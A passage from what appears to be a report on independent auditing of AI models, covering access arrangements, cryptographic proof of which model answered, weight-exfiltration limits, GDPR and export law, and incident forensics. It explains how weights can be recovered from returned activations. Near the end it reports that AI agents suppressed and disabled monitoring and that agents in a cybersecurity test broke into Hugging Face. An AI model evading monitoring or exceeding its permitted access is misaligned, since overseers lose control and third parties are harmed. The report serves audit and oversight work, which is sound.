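The list of controls has no entry for model manipulation, even though the matrix rates that risk as high for anyone who can change a model. "Sandboxed fine-tuning", which is listed as a control against jailbreaks, would help. The auditor would alter an isolated copy, not the version that customers use, and the owner would delete the copy afterwards.

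Other controls could interfere with an audit. A strict ban on "distillation-style" logging, which means collecting a model's answers to train an imitation, could also block the lie test described earlier, because that test trains a classifier on the model's answers. The contract should therefore ban training a competing model and expressly permit the audit's own dataset. Session log reviews could also interfere, because they show the owner the test questions.

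### Four ways to give access

| Arrangement | What the auditor can compute | What it hides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room on the owner's premises | Almost anything, including gradients and fine-tuning if the owner allows them | Little from the auditor, who still can't take the weights away | Travel and supervision |
| Remote interface that returns activations | The operations the owner has built into it | The weights, unless the auditor collects enough activations to work them out | Engineering, and delay whenever the auditor needs a new operation |
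| Trusted execution environment | Any program that both sides have approved | The weights from the auditor, and the test questions from the owner | Special hardware, and little freedom to explore |
| Cryptographic proof of which model answered | Nothing about the internals | The weights and the activations | About 70 to 95 times the normal computing, for the leading prototype |

**Secure rooms.** In a typical secure room, the computer has no internet connection or usable USB ports, and the auditor leaves their phone outside. The owner checks any notes and results before the auditor takes them out. A secure room suits exploratory work, because an auditor who sees something strange in one layer can look at the next one immediately. The auditor has to trust the owner's machine, but bringing a separate program to compute the file hashes helps confirm that the right model is on it.

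**Remote interfaces.** The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US academic project, already lets researchers read and alter the activations of large open-weight models on its servers. The owner of a closed model could build something similar, but would have to choose carefully what it returns. In the toy loan model from the start of this report, an applicant with an income of 3 and a debt of 1 produced a first intermediate value of 0.5. An applicant with an income of 2 and the same debt would produce 0. Someone who saw both values could work out two of the weights:

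- the income fell by 1 and the value fell by 0.5, so the weight on income is 0.5
- 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and the value was only 0.5, so the weight on debt is −1

The same method works on a large model if the interface returns the numbers entering and leaving a single matrix of weights. For a matrix that takes in 8,192 numbers, the method needs about 8,192 suitable examples, which a few long documents could supply. Returning the numbers from only one layer in the middle of the model is much safer, because many unknown steps lie between the prompt and that layer. Summaries are safer still, so the auditor testing for lies could start with the 264 numbers per reply described earlier.

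**Trusted execution environments.** A trusted execution environment runs a program in isolation, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to see inside. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that the hardware signs a certificate identifying the code it is running, which an auditor can compare with the fingerprint of the published code. In an audit, the owner would load the encrypted weights and the auditor would load the secret test questions. The approved program might release only one lie score per reply. It should also hash the weights, because a certificate for the code doesn't show which model the owner loaded.

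According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, this isolation technology is usable now, but on Nvidia's H100 chip it doesn't protect against sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract its secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. Whoever hosts the machine therefore has the best chance of attacking it, which puts the test questions at greater risk if the model's owner hosts it and the weights at greater risk if the auditor does.

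A recent incident shows that using this hardware does not guarantee security. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then disconnected three of them. Miller reports that one was apparently Phala, which runs models only in trusted execution environments. This doesn't prove that anyone broke the isolation, since a prompt can also leak before it reaches the protected machine.

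### Proving which model answered

An auditor who has examined a model also needs to know that customers are getting the same one. An owner could show the auditor a well-behaved version and sell a different one, and the auditor might not be able to detect the switch from the model's answers alone.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system for checking that a reply came from a particular model. The company's Frontier Red Team built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash does. For each reply, the owner then computes a proof that the committed model produced it. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning that anyone who checks it learns that the claim is true but nothing more about the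 weights.

Zero-knowledge checks used to be far too slow for large models. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) described them as thousands of times slower than running the model normally. FlashProve needs about 72 times the normal amount of computing per chip, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

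The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token. One H100 chip could prove about 110 tokens a second. Making the commitment took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check.

Few owners would spend that much computing time for every customer, but it would be feasible for an audit. Proving 10,000 requests of that length would take one H100 about 26 hours, and checking them one after another would take about 47 hours. Checking a random sample would be faster. If an owner secretly used another model for 5% of replies, a sample of 100 would miss every substitution less than 1% of the time.

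Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify the protocol. However, Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match, and that nobody has formally verified the program that produces the protocol's proofs. A mistake in that program shouldn't make a checker accept a false claim, because a separate program checks the proofs, but the mistake could still leak information about the weights.

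The zero-knowledge part is very important for closed models. *Sable* (2026) describes a similar system without it and estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. That system is better suited to open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

#### Why a proof of identity is not an inspection

A FlashProve proof shows which model produced a reply, but not how the model arrived at it. If the committed model lies or has a backdoor, every proof will still be valid, because that model did produce the replies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) extends the idea to confirm that a provider used the hidden prompt and amount of reasoning it advertised. This would catch an owner who kept the same weights but changed the instructions. But the system deliberately hides the prompt, the reasoning and the activations, so an auditor still can't inspect them.

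Such a proof is most useful after an inspection. The auditor could study the weights in a secure room, watch the owner compute the commitment from the same files, and publish the commitment with the report. Customers could then use the proof to check that the audited model was the one answering them.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to an audit. The owner commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses a test, and the owner proves the result. Because the owner commits first, they can't train a special version for that test. The auditor still gets only a result. In principle, an owner could also prove the output of the auditor's lie detector on a hidden layer, which would be a narrow kind of inspection. FlashProve, however, proves only replies.

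### Limiting how much data can leave

Weights are large files, so an owner can make them harder to steal by slowing the connection out of the machines that hold them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had started to do this. Take a model with one trillion weights, stored at eight bits each:

- size: 1 trillion × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits, or about one terabyte
- at 10 megabits a second: 8 trillion ÷ 10 million = 800,000 seconds, or about **nine days**
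- at 1 megabit a second: 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about **93 days**

During a six-week audit, a thief could copy the whole model more than four times at the higher speed, but less than half of it at the lower one. Rounding each weight to four bits would cut the copying time at the lower speed from 93 days to 46, only slightly longer than the audit. The speed limit also has to apply to all accounts combined, since ten accounts at 1 megabit each would restore the higher speed. Capping the total data transferred would help too. With a 10-gigabyte cap for the entire audit, a thief could get at most 1% of the original file.

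These limits slow down honest work too. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and produces 8,192 numbers per layer for each token. Suppose an auditor records 500 replies of 1,000 tokens, at two bytes per number:

| What leaves the owner's systems | Size | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer | 655 GB | 61 days |
| One layer | 8 GB | 18 hours |
| A summary of 264 numbers per reply | 0.26 MB | 2 seconds |

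The auditor should therefore do the heavy computing on the owner's machines and export only the results.

A slow connection protects only large files. A description of the architecture or a training recipe might fit in a few kilobytes, which is enough to help a competitor build a similar model. A slow connection also doesn't stop someone from carrying the data out of the building, since a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

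### What a security certificate shows about an auditor

The auditor will usually end up with some confidential material, even if only notes and results. Companies often ask anyone who handles their data for an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A certification body checks that an organisation identifies its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews whether they work. An independent accountant writes a SOC 2 report, using criteria set by the American accounting profession. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, and lists any failures, so it is more useful than a Type 1 report.

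Both documents cover only the systems within a stated scope. An auditor might have a certificate for its office network but analyse activations on a separate server that nobody has assessed. Neither document shows that the auditor is competent at auditing models, or that it could withstand a foreign intelligence service, one of the threats that owners of frontier models worry about.

In its account of the two attacks in spring 2026, METR explains what the attackers tried and what it thinks they obtained, details that a certificate wouldn't contain. An organisation that publishes its near-misses is probably more likely to report a real breach. METR's November report on Anthropic appeared with redactions, which shows that METR will let an owner remove secrets before publication. But METR wrote the account of the attacks itself, and it can report only the intrusions it noticed. An owner should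 still ask where METR stores its notes, who can read them and when it deletes them.

A university team may have no certificate. The owner can instead lend the team devices and keep all the data on its own systems. Anthropic, for example, supplied equipment to METR. The auditor's security then matters less, but transcripts that contain personal data still need separate protection.

### Export controls

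Export controls can limit who may see a model's weights, even in a secure room. Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the US counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, and letting them read it on a screen can be enough. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents or to people with refugee status or asylum in the US.

US export rules for model weights have recently become simpler. In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export category for the weights of the most powerful closed models. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rules. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the category, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The official text of that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access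 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the government never enforced the earlier rules.

No US export category now names model weights, so most weights probably fall into the catch-all category for ordinary goods and technology. An owner in California could usually show such weights to a Chinese citizen on a work visa without a licence. A licence may still be needed for people and organisations on US restricted lists, for embargoed countries, and for weapons-related uses. A model built for military work may come under stricter rules. The owner also has to consider what else the auditor could see, since other technology on the premises may be controlled separately.

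Some owners may still want to exclude foreign staff for security reasons. They should get legal advice first, because US law restricts employment discrimination by citizenship and national origin, and an export rule that is no longer in force is a weak justification for it.

The November rule mainly concerns computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. An audit needs far fewer, but the limit appears to count all such customers of a data centre together, so a Chinese-owned auditor could still have trouble renting chips. The government could still change the rule, and Morrison Foerster gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

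Open-weight models raise fewer problems, because US export rules generally don't cover published technology. A US university can, for example, let students of any nationality study a downloaded copy of Qwen. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Any new licensing requirement for weights might face a constitutional challenge. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway.

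China, by contrast, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

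An auditor outside China could therefore continue to study DeepSeek or Qwen weights that are already public. Studying a closed Chinese model would be harder. Loading a restricted model into a trusted execution environment in London looks like deploying it abroad, even if nobody there can read the weights. Sending ordinary queries to a server in China should be fine, but an interface that returned activations would reveal much more than the drafters probably had in mind.

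ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A foreign auditor who wants an unreleased checkpoint from a Chinese owner should ask for proof of registration before the owner sends any files.

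## Handling personal data in weights, logs and transcripts

Securing the weights protects the model's owner but does little for a person whose email address the model learned in training or a customer whose conversation is in the logs, neither of whom agreed to an audit. Goyal and colleagues note that owners cite personal information as a reason to refuse deeper access. They also note that people have extracted training data through ordinary API queries. Refusing to share activations therefore doesn't remove the risk.

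### How training data comes back out

Extraction means recovering training data that a model has memorised. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers sent the same blank email header 5,000 times to GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model. Its training data included the Enron emails, a collection of messages from a failed energy company, and the replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from that collection over three runs. Anyone who can send prompts can extract data this way, so an auditor could do it by accident.

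*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested a model that had been further trained on Enron emails and can fill gaps anywhere in a passage. With the most effective prompts, the model correctly filled in 6.33% of the missing email addresses and 4.56% of the missing phone numbers. On emails it had never seen, where it could only guess, the rates were 0.11% and 0.05%.

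An extraction test needs that comparison with unseen text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT repeating a Star Trek quotation that was probably in its training data, and then repeating newly written prose just as exactly. Models also generate fake email addresses that look real, so an auditor who counts every string in email format will overstate the leak.

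No single memorisation rate applies to all models. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and stresses that these are averages for particular models, datasets and methods. According to *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), earlier research found more memorisation in larger models, for repeated text, and with prompts that included more of the original context. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that extraction rises sharply once sensitive information appears often enough in fine-tuning data, but that this threshold varies between models and even between training runs.

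White-box access makes extracting personal data easier. An auditor can calculate the probability the model assigns to a particular phone number without waiting for the number to appear in its output, and can use gradients to search for prompts that produce it. Activations can also reveal what someone typed. Nikolaou and colleagues reconstructed exact prompts from a model's activations in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). An auditor should therefore protect full activations from real conversations as carefully as the conversations themselves.

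### Are the weights themselves personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as information relating to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights meet that definition, an auditor in the EU needs a legal justification just to store them.

In July 2024, the data protection regulator for the German state of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. The regulator reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and adjusts the weights to reflect how the fragments relate, so the model contains no record of a person that someone could look up. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and people's rights to see or erase their data apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model.

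The Hamburg regulator knew about extraction attacks but thought such attacks could take disproportionate effort. This is the weakest part of its argument, because sending 5,000 blank email headers takes very little effort.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely, taking into account all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use:

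- someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data
- someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not

Regulators have to decide this case by case, using the developer's evidence. Some models can't pass, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* also reads the opinion as disagreeing with the view that people's rights don't apply to the model.

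#### The ruling in *EDPS v SRB*

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* on when coded data counts as personal data. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the collapse of Banco Popular and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*, the ruling requires an assessment from the recipient's perspective, so coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who can't reasonably identify anyone. Chiara (2025) calls this the "relative approach" in a case note.

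The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain a limit that PPC Land's summary leaves out: the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on the sender's perspective when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. An AI company that removes names from conversations before giving them to an auditor may likewise have to tell its users about the auditor.

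The ruling concerned written comments, but by the same logic a file of weights might be personal data for an auditor who has gradients and a list of names to test, and anonymous for a hospital that only uses the model to summarise medical papers. A cautious auditor would treat weights as personal data once a test has recovered a real person's details, and record the reasons for any earlier assumption that they were anonymous.

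The EDPB also says in its opinion that an organisation deploying someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully, and that the check should be more detailed when the risk is higher. An auditor who studies an open-weight model offline can reasonably start by searching for adverse rulings by courts or regulators.

### What the Digital Omnibus changes

The Digital Omnibus has two parts, and so far only the part on AI is law. The Official Journal of the European Union published that part on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It changes the rules on using sensitive data to test for bias, but not the GDPR's definition of personal data.

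The other part would amend the GDPR. Under the European Commission's original proposal, described in Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), information would be personal data only for a holder who could identify the person with reasonably available means, and developing or operating AI would count as a legitimate interest. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, which represents member states, deleted both changes.

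The Council of the EU then agreed its negotiating position and announced it on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data. However, the AI provision returned as Article 88bis. The privacy group noyb complains in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" would become lawful, while White describes the same changes as clarifications with safeguards.

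Article 88bis might help auditors too, since studying a model seems to be processing "in the context of AI". But the European Parliament had not adopted a position when the Council agreed its own, and talks can't start until it does. For now, auditors have to follow the existing GDPR.

### The auditor's steps under the GDPR

#### Controller or processor

A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Which role a party has depends more on what it does than on what the contract calls it.

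| Arrangement | Auditor's likely role | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor runs the owner's test plan on its instructions | Processor | The parties need a written data processing contract |
| The auditor chooses the question and the methods | Controller | The auditor needs its own lawful basis and answers to regulators |
| Both sides decide the purpose and methods together | Joint controllers | They must agree who carries out which duties |

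An independent auditor will usually be a controller, at least for the transcripts it creates. For example, under the draft scope clause earlier in this report, the auditor chooses the prompts and methods.

Under the EDPB's consultation draft guidelines, these roles also affect whether data counts as personal. A processor must treat data as personal if the controller can identify the people in it. An independent recipient can judge by whether it could identify them itself. The EDPB's example is a research institute that receives patient records it can't link to anyone. The GDPR may therefore not apply to an independent auditor's use of a coded dataset that would be personal data for a contractor. Embedded evaluators should not count on this, because they may be able to look people up in the owner's systems.

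#### A lawful basis

A controller needs one of the GDPR's lawful bases. Consent rarely works for training data, since the auditor can't contact everyone in it. A public body may be able to rely on a task that the law gives it, and a private auditor will usually rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB sets out a three-step test, which an auditor checking whether an assistant lies could apply as follows:

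1. **Identify the interest.** It must be lawful, clearly stated and real. "Finding out whether this assistant gives customers false answers" is much better than "AI safety research".
2. **Check necessity.** If invented prompts would answer the question, the auditor doesn't need customers' conversations. If it does need some, 500 may be enough.
3. **Balance the interests.** The auditor weighs the value of the audit against the effect on the people in the data, including whether they would expect this use. Someone who posted on a public forum may expect it more than someone who described an illness to a chatbot.

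Sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity, religion or sexuality, also needs a separate exemption. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling that a dataset collected as a whole falls entirely under the stricter rules if it contains even one sensitive item and the items can't be separated at the time of collection. A random sample of chatbot conversations will almost certainly contain a sensitive item.

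University auditors may be able to use the GDPR's research provisions, which treat research as compatible with the purpose of the original data collection. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the EDPB has consulted on guidance about these provisions. A Council of the EU working paper on the GDPR reform suggests defining research partly by its independence, public benefit and verifiable results. An independent audit could meet that definition, but a private test whose results only the model's owner sees might not.

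#### Risks, minimisation and retention

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Reading thousands of private conversations probably meets that test. The assessment should describe the audit, explain why it needs the data, and list what could go wrong and how the auditor will prevent it. If the auditor is a processor, the owner does the assessment and the auditor helps.

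NTIA reports that researchers usually limit what they collect, obscure sensitive data before storing it and follow an ethics board's requirements. A white-box auditor can go further by leaving the text on the owner's machines and exporting only the 264 numbers per reply described earlier. Those numbers aren't automatically anonymous. The EDPB warns in its guidelines that detailed records with many values per person are generally easier to link back to someone, so exporting only totals for the whole sample is safer.

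The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period. An auditor needs to keep enough evidence for others to check the result, but not every transcript. It could keep the prompts, code, file hashes and totals, and delete the transcripts on a fixed date, such as three months after the report. Old logs may be gone by the time an audit starts. Article 26(6) of the AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. This duty is one of the delayed rules, so it does not apply before December 2027.

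#### Transfers abroad

If an evaluator in California opens logs containing personal data on a server in Frankfurt, the model's owner has probably transferred that data to the US, even if nobody downloads a file. The GDPR allows transfers to countries that the European Commission considers to have adequate protection. For the US, the Commission's finding covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. To join, an organisation must be under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation, which excludes most nonprofits.

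Several of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits, and they will usually need the EU's standard contractual clauses and an assessment of whether US law undermines those clauses. It may be easier to have a European colleague do the work that involves personal data. The UK GDPR requires much the same steps as the EU version but has its own transfer contracts.

### Testing who was in the training data

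A membership test checks whether a particular record was in the training data. One simple version tests whether the model assigns the record a higher probability than it assigns similar records that were not in the training data. Auditors use membership tests to check a model owner's claim to have excluded certain data, and to remove false results from extraction tests.

An auditor has to collect records about real people to test whether they were in the training data, and collecting those records is already processing personal data. Each result is a new claim about someone. If the training data came from an addiction clinic, a finding that someone was probably in it reveals something about their health. The claim is personal data even if it's wrong, and the GDPR's accuracy rule applies to it.

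Many of these claims can be wrong even when the test looks fairly good. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 people, of whom 50 were really in the data. The test identifies 60% of those 50 and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else:

- correct matches: 50 × 0.6 = **30**
- false matches: 950 × 0.1 = **95**
- share of matches that are correct: 30 ÷ 125 = **24%**

The test also misses 20 people who were in the data. An auditor who told all 125 flagged people that the model had been trained on their records would be wrong about three-quarters of them. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would reduce the false matches to about 10, so roughly three in four matches would be correct.

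The rates are more useful to the audit than the 125 names. A 60% hit rate with 10% false alarms is good evidence that the model retains traces of its training data, and the auditor can report it without naming anyone. If the owner cooperates, the auditor can avoid testing for real people by adding invented ones to the fine-tuning data of a test copy and checking how many can be recovered. This shows how readily the model memorises, but not which real records it already contains.

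### Sensitive data in bias tests

An auditor often can't tell whether a lending model treats ethnic groups differently without knowing applicants' ethnicity. The AI Act used to specifically permit only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data for such checks. The new Article 4a extends that permission to providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) for all AI systems and models. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that lawmakers restored the strict necessity requirement, which the European Commission had wanted to relax to ordinary necessity.

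The text in Osborne Clarke's redline sets six conditions for using sensitive data:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work
- technical limits prevent reuse, with strong security and measures such as replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties and with records of who looked
- no other party receives the data or gets access to it
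- the provider or deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- its records explain why it needed the data

For most systems, the possible bias must also be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination.

The fourth condition is a serious obstacle for outside auditors. They are normally neither the provider nor the deployer, so Article 4a gives them no permission of their own, and the owner seems unable to share the data with them. A contractor acting only on the owner's instructions might argue that it isn't an "other party", but the article has no wording that confirms this.

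The auditor can send its code to the owner instead. The owner runs it on the applicants' data, perhaps with the auditor watching a screen that shows no individual records, and returns only the approval rate and the number of people in each group. The auditor should combine very small groups, since a 0% approval rate in a group of two reveals both decisions. To check that the owner used the right data, the auditor can ask for hashes of the input files and include invented applicants with known results.

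Independent auditors can also test for bias without relying on Article 4a, by recruiting volunteers who give explicit consent or by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. These pairs are good at revealing direct discrimination, but they can miss bias that works through real differences, such as where people live.

### User conversations

Anyone who opens a conversation log can read the personal data in it, whereas training data may be years old and hard to extract from a model. Users discuss illnesses, debts and legal problems with chatbots, and often describe relatives who have never used the service. An audit of a deployed assistant may still need these conversations, because invented prompts can miss the situations in which the assistant fails.

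Model owners make different promises about who may see users' messages. The table compares terms from 2025. An auditor should check both the current terms and those in force when the messages were written.

| Owner | Consumer conversations | Business conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The privacy policy allows disclosure to service providers and business partners for purposes that include research and auditing | The customer's content is confidential; Anthropic may share it with employees, agents and advisers who need it |
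| OpenAI | The privacy policy allows disclosure to vendors who act on OpenAI's instructions; it doesn't list independent evaluators | OpenAI uses the content to provide the service, comply with the law and enforce its policies |
| Google | The Gemini privacy notice tells users that human reviewers, including outside contractors, read some chats after Google separates them from accounts | Google Cloud processes customers' data on their instructions |

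Anthropic's consumer policy fits an outside audit most easily because it mentions auditing. But a user might take "auditing" to mean checks of the company's accounts or security, so a clearer policy would name AI safety evaluators. OpenAI's wording fits a contractor better than an independent auditor, who by definition doesn't take instructions on what to find. Google warns users that strangers may read their chats, but its notice describes reviewers working to improve Google's products.

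None of the business terms clearly allows an owner to give customers' conversations to an independent auditor. When a hospital uses a model through an API, the hospital is usually the controller and the model's owner is its processor. The auditor should get written permission from both the hospital and the owner.

#### When a broken promise is deceptive

The FTC, which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, even if the company didn't intend to mislead anyone. If an owner tells users that only contractors acting on its instructions can see their chats, and then gives the chats to a university team that sets its own questions, the FTC could argue that the promise was false, even if the team meant well.

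In 2023, the FTC accused the online counselling company BetterHelp of sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. Sharing data for a safety audit is much easier to defend than sharing it for advertising, but the legal question in both cases is whether the company broke its promise to users. The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI covered privacy policies.

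If an owner rewrites its policy to fix the problem, it's safer to announce the change, apply it to new conversations, and ask for consent to use old ones. The FTC warned in 2024 that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to adopt looser data practices and tell people only through a retroactive change to its terms.

An auditor might have to delete results built from improperly shared conversations, such as a lie detector trained on them. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built with improperly used photos. The auditor should therefore ask the owner to confirm in the contract that its privacy terms allow the sharing, and should read those terms itself.

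An auditor can often avoid reading private conversations. The model's owner can run the auditor's detector on its own logs and return only the totals, or ask users to donate conversations. WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, came from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. Volunteers may avoid embarrassing subjects, so a donated sample could miss the conversations where a false answer would do the most harm.

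### If personal data turns up unexpectedly

An auditor who finds a real person's details in an output, an activation file or a log should:

1. Stop the test that produced them, and not prompt for more about that person.
2. Restrict access to the file. Don't paste the details into email, a chat channel or another AI model.
3. Record the time, the prompt, the model version and the kind of data, without copying the details into the record.
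4. Avoid contacting the person or searching for them online to check whether the details are real. Ask the owner to check the training data instead.
5. Tell the owner promptly through the security contact named in the contract. For an open-weight model, use the developer's reporting address.
6. Ask a data protection officer or lawyer whether this is a personal data breach, for example because the auditor has opened a log it had no permission to see. A controller normally has 72 hours from discovering a breach to notify the regulator, unless a risk to people is unlikely. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay.
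7. Delete the details if the audit doesn't need them. If they are evidence of a serious fault, or a regulator or court may want them, keep one encrypted copy and get legal advice before deleting anything.
8. Change the prompts or add a filter before restarting the test, and update the impact assessment.

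## Examining a model after an incident or in a lawsuit

An auditor should normally delete conversations that are no longer needed for the audit, but after an incident the same conversations may be evidence, and deleting them can be unlawful. An auditor studies how a model generally behaves, and can often repeat a test next month on a slightly newer version. A forensic investigator has to establish what happened on one occasion and often has only one chance to do so, because an update, an edited prompt or a routine log deletion may destroy the only record of the event.

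### Preserving the evidence

Take the earlier example of a financial advisory firm whose AI assistant makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm will want to correct the assistant's instructions and restart it. It should do the following first:

1. Cut off the assistant's access to payments and outside networks, but avoid resetting its machine, whose memory may hold records that exist nowhere else.
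2. Suspend automatic deletion and updates. Ask the model's provider in writing to keep the exact version and its own logs, since providers regularly retire old versions.
3. Copy the whole configuration: the model's version identifier, system prompt, sampling settings (which control how randomly it picks words), safety filters, tool list, stored memory and software versions.
4. Copy the full record of the session, including user prompts, retrieved documents, every tool call and what each tool returned. A summary written by the assistant is no substitute.
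5. Hash every file, lock the originals and work only on copies.
6. Record each system's clock error. If the payment server runs 40 seconds fast, the transaction may appear to come before the instruction that caused it.

Logs are more reliable if they are kept on a separate system that allows new entries but no changes to existing ones. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

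A custody log records who held each item and what they did with it. The firm's might begin like this, with initials standing for full names:

| Time (UTC) | Item | Hash (shortened) | Action | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:14 | A1: session log | 7c1e…90b4 | Exported from the log server | LO, firm |
| 3 March, 09:31 | A2: prompt, settings and tool list | e05a…3f12 | Copied before any edits | LO, firm |
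| 3 March, 11:05 | A1 and A2 | Both match | Handed over on an encrypted drive | LO to RM, investigator |
| 3 March, 11:40 | A1, working copy | 7c1e…90b4 | Copied for analysis; original locked away | RM |
| 5 March, 10:02 | A3: model weights | b83d…c6a7 | Provider confirmed the hash and kept the file | Provider's engineer to RM |

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since LO exported it. The log may still have been inaccurate at that point, so the investigator should compare it with records from another source, such as the bank.

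The investigator can then replay the session on the preserved model, with simulated payments. Language models usually pick words partly at random, and small differences in hardware can change their answers even with the same settings. The investigator should therefore write down the test in advance, run it many times and report every result. If 100 replays produce no unauthorised transaction, the assistant may still make one in about 3% of such sessions, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that 100 replays would produce none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

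In the US, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If data is lost because the company didn't take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data can't be replaced, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm. The harshest penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the lost data was unfavourable to the company, require proof that the company meant to keep the data from the other side. The GDPR lets a company refuse a request to erase data it needs for legal claims, but that doesn't justify keeping every conversation indefinitely.

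### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. Goyal and colleagues say the attack did not have to be reported under California's SB 53, because the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, focusing on harm outside an evaluation. They describe METR's inquiry as the only external investigation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and started work at its offices that evening. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free API credits.

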